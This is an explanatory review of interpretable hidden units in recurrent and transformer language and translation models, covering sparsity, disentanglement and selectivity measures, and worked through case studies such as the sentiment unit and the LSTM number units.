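# Sparsity, disentanglement and interpretable hidden units in language and translation models

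## Hidden units, sparsity and what it means for a unit to be selective

A neural network that models or translates language represents each word as a list of numbers, usually several hundred to several thousand long. Each place in the list is a hidden unit, which many papers call a neuron, and the number it holds for a particular word is its activation. Training determines how these units behave, without anyone assigning them meanings. Some come to track a property that a person can name, such as the tense of a verb, the position of a word in its sentence or the sentiment of a review. A unit that responds to one such property and to little else is selective, or monosemantic. Many other units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated properties.

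Whether people can understand a network by examining its parts depends partly on how common selective units are, what produces them, and how the network processes text.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight learned in training, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve called the activation function. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (Lipton, Berkowitz and Elkan, 2015) describes the common activation functions. The sigmoid, σ, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1. The rectifier, or ReLU, is max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

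A recurrent network takes in text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and carries a state forward. Write xₜ for the vector that stands for token t, and hₜ for the hidden units after that token. Then

hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

where W and U are tables of weights and b is a list of offsets. The same weights serve at every step. After ten words the state depends on all ten, but the first nine can affect it only through h₉.

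Networks of this design are hard to train to remember information over many steps. Training works backwards from errors, and the correction for an early word is multiplied by the recurrent weights once per step. In a network with one hidden unit and a recurrent weight of 0.9, ignoring the activation function, the correction shrinks over fifty steps to 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent, of its original size. With a weight of 1.1, it grows more than a hundredfold.

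The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, gets around this by giving each unit a memory cell cₜ whose content carries over by addition. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, write the update as

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

where ⊙ means multiplication unit by unit. The vector gₜ is the proposed new content, between −1 and 1. The other three are gates, between 0 and 1: the forget gate fₜ sets how much old content stays, the input gate iₜ how much new content enters, and the output gate oₜ how much of the cell shows in hₜ. The network computes all four from xₜ and hₜ₋₁. Suppose a cell holds 0.9. As long as f = 1 and i = 0, it holds 0.9 for any number of words. At a word where f = 0, i = 1 and g = −0.5, it switches to −0.5.

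Each LSTM cell has its own gates, and its old content never directly enters another cell's update. This gives some reason to study LSTM units individually. Each unit has two activations, the cell state cₜ and the hidden state hₜ, and researchers differ in which they examine.

Translation usually involves two networks, an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder that produces the target sentence. In early versions the encoder passed the decoder one vector of fixed length, however long the sentence was. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected a bottleneck there and let the decoder draw on the encoder's vectors for every source word, a mechanism they called attention. Before producing target word i, the decoder computes a score eᵢⱼ for each source word j from its own previous state and the encoder's vector hⱼ.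 It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average:

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

zᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

The first line is the softmax function. If a source sentence has two words with scores 2 and 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Bahdanau and colleagues' encoder has two recurrent networks, one running forwards and one backwards, each with 1,000 hidden units. A forward unit can therefore depend only on the current word and those before it, and a backward unit only on the current word and those after it.

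Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped recurrence altogether. In their transformer all the tokens of a text pass through a stack of layers in parallel, and only attention moves information between positions. Each token's vector yields a query, a key and a value by way of learned weights. With these stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, and with dₖ for the length of a key,

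Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

so that a token takes in most from the tokens whose keys best match its query. Several such operations, the attention heads, run side by side. Then comes the MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately:

MLP(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

In the original model, x has 512 entries, and the list of numbers after the rectifier and before W₂ has 2,048. Those 2,048 numbers are the layer's hidden units. The network adds each layer's output to its input, so a running sum, called the residual stream, passes up through the layers.

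What one MLP unit contributes is easiest to see in the form that Li, You and colleagues (2022), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, use, which leaves out the offsets:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ max(0, kᵢ · x) vᵢ

Unit i compares the incoming vector with a fixed pattern kᵢ. If they match, the unit adds a fixed vector vᵢ to the output, scaled by how closely they match.

Many current language models have a gated unit instead. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed several versions, and *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) names PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted the one called SwiGLU:

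MLP(x) = (Swish(xA) ⊙ xB) C, with Swish(z) = z · σ(z)

The weight tables A, B and C are called the gate, up and down projections. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the product in brackets, before the down projection, as the unit. Unlike a rectified unit, it can take large positive values for some words and large negative values for others, because the factor xB can have either sign. Swish also almost never gives exactly zero, so counting zeros no longer shows which units are off.

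### Units and directions

A direction is a list of weights, one for each unit, and its value for a given word is the weighted sum of the activations. A single unit is the special case where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe a network as representing features, meaning properties of its input, as directions that only sometimes coincide with units.

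An example with two units shows the difference. Let tense be +1 for past and −1 for present, and number be +1 for plural and −1 for singular. Suppose that after training, unit 1 equals tense plus number, and unit 2 equals tense minus number.

| Word | Tense | Number | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| were | +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 |
| was | +1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| are | −1 | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| is | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

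Unit 1 is 0 for both "was" and "are", which differ in tense and in number. Unit 2 is 0 for both "were" and "is", which also differ in both. Neither property can be read reliably from one unit alone, but half the sum of the two units gives the tense exactly, and half their difference gives the number. With the units plotted as axes, the tense and number directions are at right angles to each other and at 45 degrees to the axes. The two properties are cleanly separated, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give each its own unit.

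Because a later layer takes weighted sums, it can use tense spread across several units as easily as tense held in a dedicated unit. There is thus no general reason for concepts to line up with units. The architecture can encourage them to line up when an operation such as a rectifier acts on each unit separately, which makes the axes special (a privileged basis). Having more features than units works against this, because the features' directions must then overlap (superposition).

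In a localist code, each concept has its own unit. In a distributed code, each concept is represented by many units and each unit helps represent many concepts, a definition from Geoffrey Hinton that *Representation Learning for Weakly Supervised Relation Extraction* (2021) repeats. Localist codes are easy to understand and can be written by hand, but distributed codes hold far more. *Toward a Universal Cortical Algorithm* (2014) gives the standard argument that capacity grows exponentially with the number of units instead of linearly. Ten on-off units can distinguish ten concepts in a localist code and 1,024 patterns in a distributed one. Overlapping patterns also help a network generalize to similar cases, and losing one unit does less damage. Neuroscientists long treated the extreme localist position as a joke, calling it the "grandmother cell" after a brain cell that would fire only for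 one's grandmother. As a result, most people working on artificial networks took distributed codes for granted and, according to *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018), rarely tested whether single units were interpretable.

Still, anyone trying to understand a trained network has practical reasons to want individual units to be meaningful. A researcher can examine each unit in a layer of 2,048, whereas directions form a continuum with no obvious place to start. To find a direction, researchers typically choose a property, label text for it and train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from the activations. This method misses properties that nobody thought to look for. Researchers can also search without labels, for instance by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions.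 The results then depend on how well the second network reproduces the original's activations, a problem that doesn't arise with units because they are already part of the model.

### Sparsity and disentanglement

"Sparsity" has three meanings in this literature, and they are easy to run together.

Feature sparsity, as Elhage and colleagues use the term, is a property of the data and does not depend on any network. Most properties a text can have are absent from most texts. For example, few sentences contain a date, fewer contain a chemical formula, and hardly any are in Basque.

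Activation sparsity means that only a few of a network's units are active, or matter, on any one input. For a rectified MLP layer, Li and colleagues measure it as the share of units with an activation above zero. If 100 of 2,048 units are above zero for a word, the share is about 5 percent.

Weight sparsity means that most of the weights are zero, so each unit receives from and sends to only a few others. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, impose it during training. They also impose some activation sparsity, which is a separate setting. In their sparsest models, roughly 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, compared with 1 activation in 4.

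Sparse activity does not make a unit selective. A unit can be silent on 99 words out of 100 and still respond to two unrelated things, such as chemical formulas and Basque. Conversely, a unit that tracks position in the sentence is active on almost every word but may be highly selective for position.

Disentanglement comes closer to what we want. A representation is usually called disentangled when separate units carry the separate factors that make the data vary. *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models* (2016) gives the example of a video of a room, where flipping the light switch changes every pixel but only one entry in a representation that has an entry for "lights on". In *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, Almudévar and Ortega (2024) note that the field has no agreed definition and describe three recurring properties. Modularity means that each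 unit captures at most one factor, compactness means that a single unit captures each factor, and explicitness means that the representation keeps all the relevant information. The two units at 45 degrees are explicit but neither modular nor compact. They do rather well by the looser standard in *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013), which requires only that a simple transformation, such as a weighted sum, recover each factor, ideally from few units. Two researchers can therefore agree on all of a network's weights and activations but disagree about whether it is disentangled, because they use different definitions.

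Language complicates this because its properties seldom vary independently. English past-tense verbs often end in "-ed", so a unit that tracks the past tense perfectly will also correlate with the ending. Almudévar and Ortega therefore allow a unit to carry information about other factors, provided it carries no more than its own factor already implies. Under this condition, a true past-tense unit should respond the same way to "sang" and "walked".

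### Two measures of selectivity

The two simplest ways to score a unit are explained variance and the F1 score. The following invented activations are for a unit that might detect text inside parentheses, in the sentence "The committee (which met twice last year) has published nothing".

| Word | Inside? | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| The | no | 0.0 |
| committee | no | 0.1 |
| which | yes | 0.3 |
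| met | yes | 0.8 |
| twice | yes | 0.9 |
| last | yes | 1.0 |
| year | yes | 1.0 |
| has | no | 0.6 |
| published | no | 0.2 |
| nothing | no | 0.1 |

Explained variance is the share of a unit's variation that disappears once one sorts the words by a property:

explained variance = 1 − (average variance within the groups) / (total variance)

The ten activations have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.146. The five words inside the parentheses have a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.068, and the five outside have a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.044. The average variance within the groups is 0.056, and 1 − 0.056/0.146 is 0.62, so being inside or outside the parentheses explains 62 percent of the unit's variance. In the earlier table, tense explains 50 percent of the variance of unit 1, and number explains the other 50 percent.

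For the F1 score one treats the unit as a detector that is on above some threshold, here 0.5. It is on for five words. Four of them are inside the parentheses and one, "has", is a false alarm, so its precision is 4/5. Of the five words inside it catches four and misses "which", so its recall is also 4/5. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.8

A threshold of 0.25 would also include "which" and raise the score to 0.91, so the threshold has to be chosen with some care. *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (Bau, Belinkov and colleagues, 2018) uses both measures, and for F1 it fits a statistical model to the activations instead of setting a threshold by hand.

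Both measures can make a unit look more selective than it is. A detector that is always on would score an F1 of 0.67 on this sentence because half the words are inside the parentheses. For a property that holds of one word in a hundred, the same detector would score 0.02. Explained variance rises with the number of groups. Every word in the example occurs once, so sorting by word identity explains 100 percent of the variance, and that figure is informative only in a much larger sample, where words recur. The parentheses also fill the middle of the sentence, so a unit that follows position could produce similar values. A high score for one property therefore supports a claim of selectivity only if competing properties score low.

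*When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* calls units that respond by lowering their activation "selectively off". Explained variance detects these units without adjustment, but F1 detects them only if activations below the threshold count as positive.

Neither measure shows that the network uses the unit. To test that, researchers ablate the unit, which means they set it to zero or another fixed value and observe what the network does worse. In translation, they often report the loss as a drop in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a machine translation matches reference translations. The choice of fixed value affects the result. The invented unit is close to zero for words outside the parentheses, so setting it to zero makes every word look like an outside word, whereas setting it to its mean of 0.5 favours neither reading.

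## Close reading of single units in recurrent language models

Researchers first studied single units in language networks by colouring a text according to one unit's activation and looking for a pattern. Between 2015 and 2019 they worked mostly on LSTMs and similar recurrent networks, which transformers have since displaced. They found the examples that later researchers set out to count, test and explain.

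### Quotation marks, line lengths and captions

Karpathy and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to predict the next character in two texts. One was Tolstoy's *War and Peace*, about 3.3 million characters of nearly plain prose, and the other was the source code of the Linux kernel, about 6.2 million characters with a much stricter structure. Their LSTMs had one to three layers of 64 to 512 units each. In the best of these networks, a few units followed easily recognizable patterns. One unit's value started high on each line and fell slightly with every character until the next line break. Researchers later found comparable counters for sentence length in translation models. Another unit was on only inside quotation marks. In the Linux network, some units were on inside comments or inside the parentheses that follow "if", and one grew more active as indentation deepened.

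The quotation unit stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters, although training propagated errors back through only 100. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the unit learned from shorter quotations and then generalized to longer ones. This is plausible because an LSTM cell can hold a value for any number of steps, and several units in their networks had forget gates above 0.9 almost all the time.

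The line counter would be useful for predicting line breaks, which come about every 70 characters in Karpathy and colleagues' copy of *War and Peace*. The LSTM predicted these breaks much better than a statistical model that used only the preceding 20 characters, and it had a similar advantage on the closing braces of long blocks of code. The LSTM clearly used more distant information, but the researchers ablated no units, so the comparison doesn't show that the information came from the units they had found.

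In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, a blog post from the same spring, Karpathy (2015) estimates that about 5 percent of units can be read in this way, or roughly 26 in a layer of 512. The post gives no rule for deciding that a unit is interpretable, and Karpathy calls many of the conclusions "slightly hand-wavy" because the hidden state is largely distributed. For example, in a network trained on Wikipedia, one unit turns on inside the double square brackets that mark a link, but only after the second opening bracket. Something else must record that the first bracket has appeared, and Karpathy guesses that another unit does this, so even a unit with a clean pattern may depend on others for its timing.

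Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, moved from characters to words. Their network had two recurrent pathways that shared word vectors and processed the same image captions. One pathway predicted the next word. The other predicted, from the whole caption, a list of numbers describing the image. Both used the gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM in which a single gate z mixes the old state with a proposed new one:

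hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ

To interpret a unit in a recurrent network with an image pathway and a next-word pathway, one study ran captions through the network, recorded the unit's activation at every word and listed the contexts with the highest values. For one unit in the image pathway, the top 20 contexts all concerned home electronics, such as "cables on it". A unit in the next-word pathway responded to a word for a vehicle followed by a verb of motion, as in "watches cars racing".

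A list of this kind cannot show whether a unit responds to a grammatical role or to the words that usually fill it. Kádár and colleagues trained a classifier to predict each word's role from both the activations and the surrounding words, then picked out the units with the largest weights. Since the classifier already had the words, a unit should get a large weight only if it adds information that the words don't provide. Several of the chosen units still look like detectors for short word lists. One responded to "his", "her" and "their", and another to "two" and "three". A more abstract unit responded to nouns that followed a preposition and an article, but all its top contexts also had to do with the outdoors, so it is hard to say whether it tracks a role, a topic or the combination.

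Some units carried information forward. The activation of one unit in the image pathway was moderate at "broccoli", dropped during "on a", rose again at "plate" and peaked at "potatoes", as if the unit were marking a second food in the same scene.

Kádár and colleagues' more general result comes from comparing the two pathways. They measured how strongly each unit's activation depended on sequences of words and on sequences of grammatical roles. Units in the next-word pathway were markedly more strongly associated with grammatical sequences than units in the image pathway. Both pathways used the same captions and word vectors, so the training task must account for much of the difference. Their interpretations of individual units are less secure, because lists of top contexts omit those that activate a unit only moderately. A polysemantic unit would look selective if its second meaning produced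 weaker responses.

### The sentiment unit

The best-known unit of this period came from a much larger network. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a single-layer LSTM variant with 4,096 units to predict the next byte (in English, usually the next character) in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They did not use labels showing which reviews were favourable. Training took about a month on four graphics processors.

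Radford and colleagues then asked what the network's state contained. They ran a review through it, took the final cell state of every unit, applied tanh, and fitted a classifier to a set of labelled reviews:

p(positive) = σ(Σᵢ wᵢhᵢ + b)

They chose the weights to minimize the prediction error plus an L1 penalty, λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|. Many classifiers instead use an L2 penalty, λ Σᵢ wᵢ², and the choice affects how many units appear to matter. Suppose two units both carry sentiment, unit 1 with strength 2 and unit 2 with strength 1, and the classifier needs 2w₁ + w₂ = 2. The L2 penalty is smallest at w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = 0.4, so both units get weight. The L1 penalty is smallest at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so only unit 1 gets weight.

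Radford and colleagues adopted the L1 penalty because it worked better with very few labelled examples, and took its success as a sign that most units were irrelevant to the task. When they inspected the weights, one unit stood out, whose final activations on IMDB film reviews formed two separate peaks, one for favourable reviews and one for unfavourable ones. A threshold on this unit classified 92.30 percent of the test reviews correctly, against 92.88 percent for a classifier using all 4,096 units. They inferred from this small gap that the unit held almost all of the network's information about sentiment.

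Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit's value while the network generated text. At +1, the network produced reviews such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it produced complaints such as "A waste of time and money." Some of the negative samples also contained praise, which they tentatively link to the training data, where five-star reviews outnumber one-star reviews by more than five to one. They print a selection of samples and don't report how often the sentiment came out as intended. Still, this is stronger evidence than text coloured by the unit's value, because changing the unit changed what the network wrote.

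They considered it an open question why the network learned such a unit, but offered two guesses. Sentiment helps to predict the text of a review, so training on reviews would tend to make a network track it, whereas training on novels might not. The LSTM's gates, which act on each unit separately, may also favour features that are represented by individual units.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, re-examined how much of the result depended on the sentiment unit. They first trained a new network the same way and again found a strongly predictive sentiment unit, though with the opposite sign, so the original unit was not a chance product of one training run. They then used the original network's weights to train classifiers on all the units, on the sentiment unit alone, and on all units except the sentiment unit.

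| Test data | All units | Sentiment unit only | All except the sentiment unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (film review sentences) | 91.76% | 88.52% | 91.87% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (short film reviews) | 87.52% | 84.52% | 86.96% |
| Customer reviews of products | 91.38% | 88.33% | 90.72% |
| IMDB (full-length film reviews) | 92.28% | 91.46% | 91.77% |

Removing the unit never lowered accuracy by more than 0.7 points, and on the Treebank accuracy rose slightly. Keeping only the unit lowered accuracy by between 0.8 and 3.2 points. The single unit came closest to the full state on IMDB, the dataset on which Radford and colleagues had based their inference.

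Donnelly and Roegiest used the Treebank to train a classifier on each of 1,000 random sets of 100 units. Most of these classifiers were more accurate than the sentiment unit, which fell in the lower tail of the distribution. Donnelly and Roegiest also removed units one after another, starting with those weighted most heavily in the full classifier. Accuracy fell to the sentiment unit's level only when about 100 of the 4,096 units were left.

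The inference from the 0.58-point gap therefore fails. A small gap means that the other units add little to what the sentiment unit already provides, which would also happen if they carried much the same information. The L1 penalty hides this kind of redundancy, as in the two-unit example. However, Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit only from the classifier's input. The LSTM still had the unit while it processed each review, and the recurrent connections could have spread the unit's value to others. Their experiment shows that the information is available elsewhere in the state, but not how well the network would track sentiment if the unit were ablated during processing. It also has no bearing on the generation experiment. The unit is best described as one that is highly informative about sentiment and influences the output, in a network that also carries sentiment in many other places.

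The sentiment unit may also track something narrower than the sentiment of the whole review. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of each Treebank test sentence, the accuracy of the classifier on all units fell from 91.76 to 52.17 percent, close to guessing. When they averaged the activations over the whole text instead of taking the final ones, accuracy stayed at 89.13 percent. On the IMDB reviews, which are about ten times longer, one added word made little difference, but ten brought accuracy down to 50.30 percent. These tests concern the whole final state, not the sentiment unit alone, but they are consistent with what Radford and colleagues saw when they coloured reviews by the unit's value: it behaved like a running estimate of local sentiment.

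### Number units in an LSTM

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019), Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues came closest to explaining how a selective unit works. They studied subject-verb agreement. In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb must agree with "boy", although the plural noun "cars" comes right before it. A network that copies the number of the latest noun will get such sentences wrong.

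Their network, which other researchers had trained on Wikipedia to predict the next word, had two layers of 650 units. For each type of sentence, they generated 600 examples per combination of singular and plural nouns. They counted the network as correct when it gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. They then set each of the 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and repeated the test.

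Units 776 and 988, both in the second layer, were the only ones whose ablation consistently reduced accuracy to around chance on the difficult sentences. Ablating unit 988 greatly reduced accuracy only when the subject was singular, and ablating unit 776 only when it was plural. The table gives accuracy for singular subjects without unit 988 and for plural subjects without unit 776.

| Sentence | Intact network | Number unit ablated |
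|---|---|---|
| the boy greets | 100% | less than 10 points lower |
| the boy openly and deliberately greets | 98.7% | 82.0% |
| the boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3% | 79.2% |
| the boy near the car greets | 99.2% | less than 10 points lower |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | 54.2% |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% |

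On a separate test set of sentences from real text, ablating the plural unit lowered accuracy from 93.9 to 75.3 percent, while ablating the singular unit had no comparable effect, so researchers using only that test set would have missed the singular unit's role. Lakretz and colleagues also report that their main findings held when they retrained the network from different random starting points and with some different settings.

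The update rule from the first section, cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜgₜ, shows how the singular unit keeps its information. The values below are invented round numbers that follow the pattern Lakretz and colleagues observed.

| Word | Forget gate f | Input gate i | Proposed content g | Cell state c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | | | | 0.3 |
| boy | 0 | 1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| near | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.9 |
| the | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
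| cars | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |

At "boy", the forget gate closes and clears the value left from earlier text, giving 0 × 0.3 = 0. The input gate opens and writes −0.9, since this unit stores "singular" as a negative number. At "near" and "the", the old value passes through unchanged. At "cars", the proposed value of 0.9 would reverse the cell's sign, but the input gate is closed and the forget gate is open, so the update is 1 × (−0.9) + 0 × 0.9 = −0.9.

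After "cars", the network must predict the verb, and the output gate opens. With o = 1, the hidden state is tanh(−0.9), or about −0.72. The unit's output weights are negative for singular verb forms and positive for plural forms. If these weights are −0.5 for "greets" and +0.5 for "greet", the unit adds 0.36 to the score of "greets" and subtracts 0.36 from that of "greet". After the softmax, this difference of 0.72 roughly doubles the odds of "greets" over "greet".

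If the subject had been "boys", the input gate of unit 988 would have stayed closed while its forget gate cleared the cell, leaving a value near zero. The plural unit would have stored a negative value instead. Setting unit 988 to zero therefore gives it about the value it would have after a plural subject anyway, which explains why ablation affects only one grammatical number at a time. The real units differ from this scheme in that the input gate stays slightly open on the word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, where the second noun carries the number.

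The gates must also open and close at the right words. To find units that could control them, Lakretz and colleagues trained a regression on the activity of all the units to predict how many grammatical phrases were still open at each word. They chose test words so that this count did not simply rise with position in the sentence. The regression explained 85 percent of the variance, and a small group of units had unusually large weights. The activity of one of these, unit 1150, rose from the subject to its verb and dropped sharply afterwards, even when a relative clause with its own verb came between them.

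Unit 1150 also had exceptionally strong connections to the gates of both number units, positive to the forget gates and negative to the input gates. If it adds 4 to the forget gate's sum and −4 to the input gate's, and all other contributions cancel, the gates' values are σ(4) = 0.98 and σ(−4) = 0.02. The number units then keep their content and are barely changed by new nouns. After the verb, unit 1150 turns negative and the effect reverses. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) describes syntax units as controlling when number units store and release their information. Ablating the whole group that includes unit 1150 lowered accuracy on most types of sentence with an intervening noun, but Lakretz and colleagues could not easily interpret any of its other members.

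The network had to store number outside the two units as well, because removing any single unit did not break agreement in "The boy greets". Lakretz and colleagues trained a classifier to read the subject's number from all the other units at the subject noun, then applied it to later words. It worked for a few words but became systematically wrong at the second noun, "cars", because those units had switched to that noun's number. The team identified ten short-range units that behaved this way. Ablating the ten together impaired agreement even in easy sentences, significantly more than ablating random groups of ten did.

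One network can thus encode the same property in both a dedicated unit and a distributed code, for different purposes. Lakretz and colleagues attribute this division to the computational burden of tracking number, so memory load may explain why selective units form. They also noticed that when the network chose the wrong verb, the two long-range units were still nearly always right, and the short-range units may have outweighed them.

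### Grammatical number in transformers

In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) studied subject-verb agreement in transformers. A transformer relies less on carrying the subject's number through the intervening words than a recurrent model does, because attention can copy it directly from the subject to the position where the model predicts the verb. They worked mainly on Pythia-70M, a small open model with six layers, and got similar results on the larger Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b.

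They looked for directions instead of units. For each attention and MLP layer of Pythia-70M, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 directions on the layer's 512-number output. They kept the directions whose values differed most clearly between pairs such as "The dog that the woman sees" and "The dogs that the woman sees". Then they swapped those values within each pair and measured the change in the model's preference for singular verbs. They used 367 verb pairs so that "is" and "are" would not dominate the result.

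A few directions had large effects. One, in the output of the first MLP layer, marks plural nouns. Lowering it on a plural subject pushes the model towards singular verbs, and raising it on a singular subject pushes the model towards plural verbs, though less effectively. Another direction, in a later attention layer, affects the choice of a plural verb only when other words separate the subject from the verb, similar to the LSTM's long-range units.

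The corresponding singular directions worked less well. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the absence of a mark, whereas the LSTM had separate units for singular and plural. They also found a direction that reliably promoted plural verbs when they artificially raised its value. In sentences with a relative clause, however, its natural value followed the noun inside the clause, and the model did not use it for agreement with the main subject. Intervening on a unit or direction can therefore show what it is able to do without showing its normal role. The same caution applies to the sentiment unit, although its activations on real reviews were consistent with the intervention.

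The study only partly answers whether a few units still encode grammatical number. It found that the property is concentrated in a few learned directions, but each direction can depend on all 512 numbers in a layer's output. Searching for directions does not establish whether any of them coincides with a single hidden unit.

### From single cases to frequency

Lakretz and colleagues studied units 776 and 988 using ablation, gate activity and connection weights, and all three pointed to the same function. Either unit is enough to refute the view that networks always spread concepts over many units. However, a handful of good cases doesn't show whether selective units are common or extremely rare.

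Estimating how common interpretable units are requires testing every unit against a criterion fixed in advance. Lakretz and colleagues tested all 1,300 units, but for only one property, so their result doesn't show what the other 1,298 track. Karpathy's figure of 5 percent covers any property that a person recognized in coloured text. It could be too low, because a unit that tracks something nobody thought of counts as uninterpretable, or too high, because a unit may also track a second property that didn't appear in the passages shown. Counts over whole models came later and use other criteria. For instance, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) starts from units that have a counterpart in a separately trained model, and finds 2,672 of them among the 36,864 MLP units of Pythia-160M, or about 7 percent.

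## Ranking, removing and changing units in recurrent translation models

A decoder produces one word at a time and stops when it produces an end marker. It has no built-in word counter, yet it must stop at a suitable point. In *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length* (2016), Xing Shi, Kevin Knight and Deniz Yuret studied how it does so and found hidden units that track length. Bau and colleagues also credit them with finding units that track a word's position in the sentence. The two findings are closely related, because if a unit rises by 0.02 at every word, its value gives the position at each word and the sentence length at the last one.

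A model can have units that carry information about length and still assign poor probabilities to translations of different lengths. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (Shi, Xiao and Knight, 2020) examines why translation models assign high probability to empty translations. One cause is label smoothing, a training technique that keeps a model from becoming fully certain of any word. If each word has a probability of 0.9, a correct 30-word translation has a probability of only about 0.04, and an empty one can easily exceed that. Another cause is that sentences of every length end in the same marker.

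### Ranking units by their counterparts in other models

Shi, Knight and Yuret chose a property and looked for units that tracked it. Bau and colleagues instead ranked all the units first, then examined what the top ones tracked. They assumed that a unit matters if a similar one appears in separately trained models, because a unit that helps with translation should recur, unlike one that arose by accident in a single training run.

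Bau and colleagues trained 18 LSTM encoder-decoders with attention on United Nations documents. Three models translated English into each of Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, and three were auto-encoders, which only reproduce the English sentence. The three models in each group were trained on separate sets of 500,000 sentences. Every model had two layers of 500 units. Bau and colleagues ranked the units in the encoder's top layer, so all the units they compared respond to English text.

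To compare a unit in one model with a unit in another, they ran the same sentences through both models and computed the Pearson correlation ρ of the two activations over all the words. It is 1 if the units rise and fall together, −1 if they mirror each other, and 0 if neither helps to predict the other by a straight line. The sign doesn't matter, because a network can store a property either way round, as the retrained sentiment unit did. Writing xᵢᵐ for unit i of model m, the two simplest scores are

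MaxCorr(xᵢᵐ) = max over m′ ≠ m and all j of |ρ(xᵢᵐ, xⱼᵐ′)|

MinCorr(xᵢᵐ) = min over m′ ≠ m of (max over j of |ρ(xᵢᵐ, xⱼᵐ′)|)

MaxCorr scores a unit by its best match in any other model, so one good counterpart is enough for a high score. MinCorr takes the unit's best match in each of the other models and keeps the weakest of these, so a high score requires a good counterpart in every model.

Two further methods allow for information that another model spreads over several units. LinReg uses linear regression to predict each unit from a weighted sum of all the units in another model, and ranks the units with the smallest squared error highest. SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) ranks directions instead of units. It keeps enough directions in each model to explain 99 percent of the variance in its activations, then finds the pairs of directions, one from each model, that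 correlate most strongly.

An invented example with three models of four units each shows how the rankings can disagree. The table gives the correlation of each unit in model A with each unit in models B and C.

| Unit of A | Correlations with B | Correlations with C | MaxCorr | MinCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.85, 0, 0, 0 | 0.80, 0, 0, 0 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0, 0.95, 0, 0 | 0, 0.30, 0, 0 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
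| 3 | 0, 0, 0.70, 0.70 | 0, 0, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.20, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.10, 0, 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

MaxCorr ranks unit 2 first because B contains a near copy of it. MinCorr ranks unit 1 first and unit 2 third, since C has nothing like unit 2. The regression ranks unit 3 first. If B's units are uncorrelated with one another, the share of variance that a regression explains is the sum of the squared correlations. For unit 3 this is 0.49 + 0.49, or 98 percent, compared with 90 percent for unit 2 and 72 percent for unit 1. Model B contains almost all the information in unit 3 but splits it between two units. SVCCA would pair unit 3 with the sum of those two units, at a correlation of 0.99. Unit 4 comes last in every ranking.

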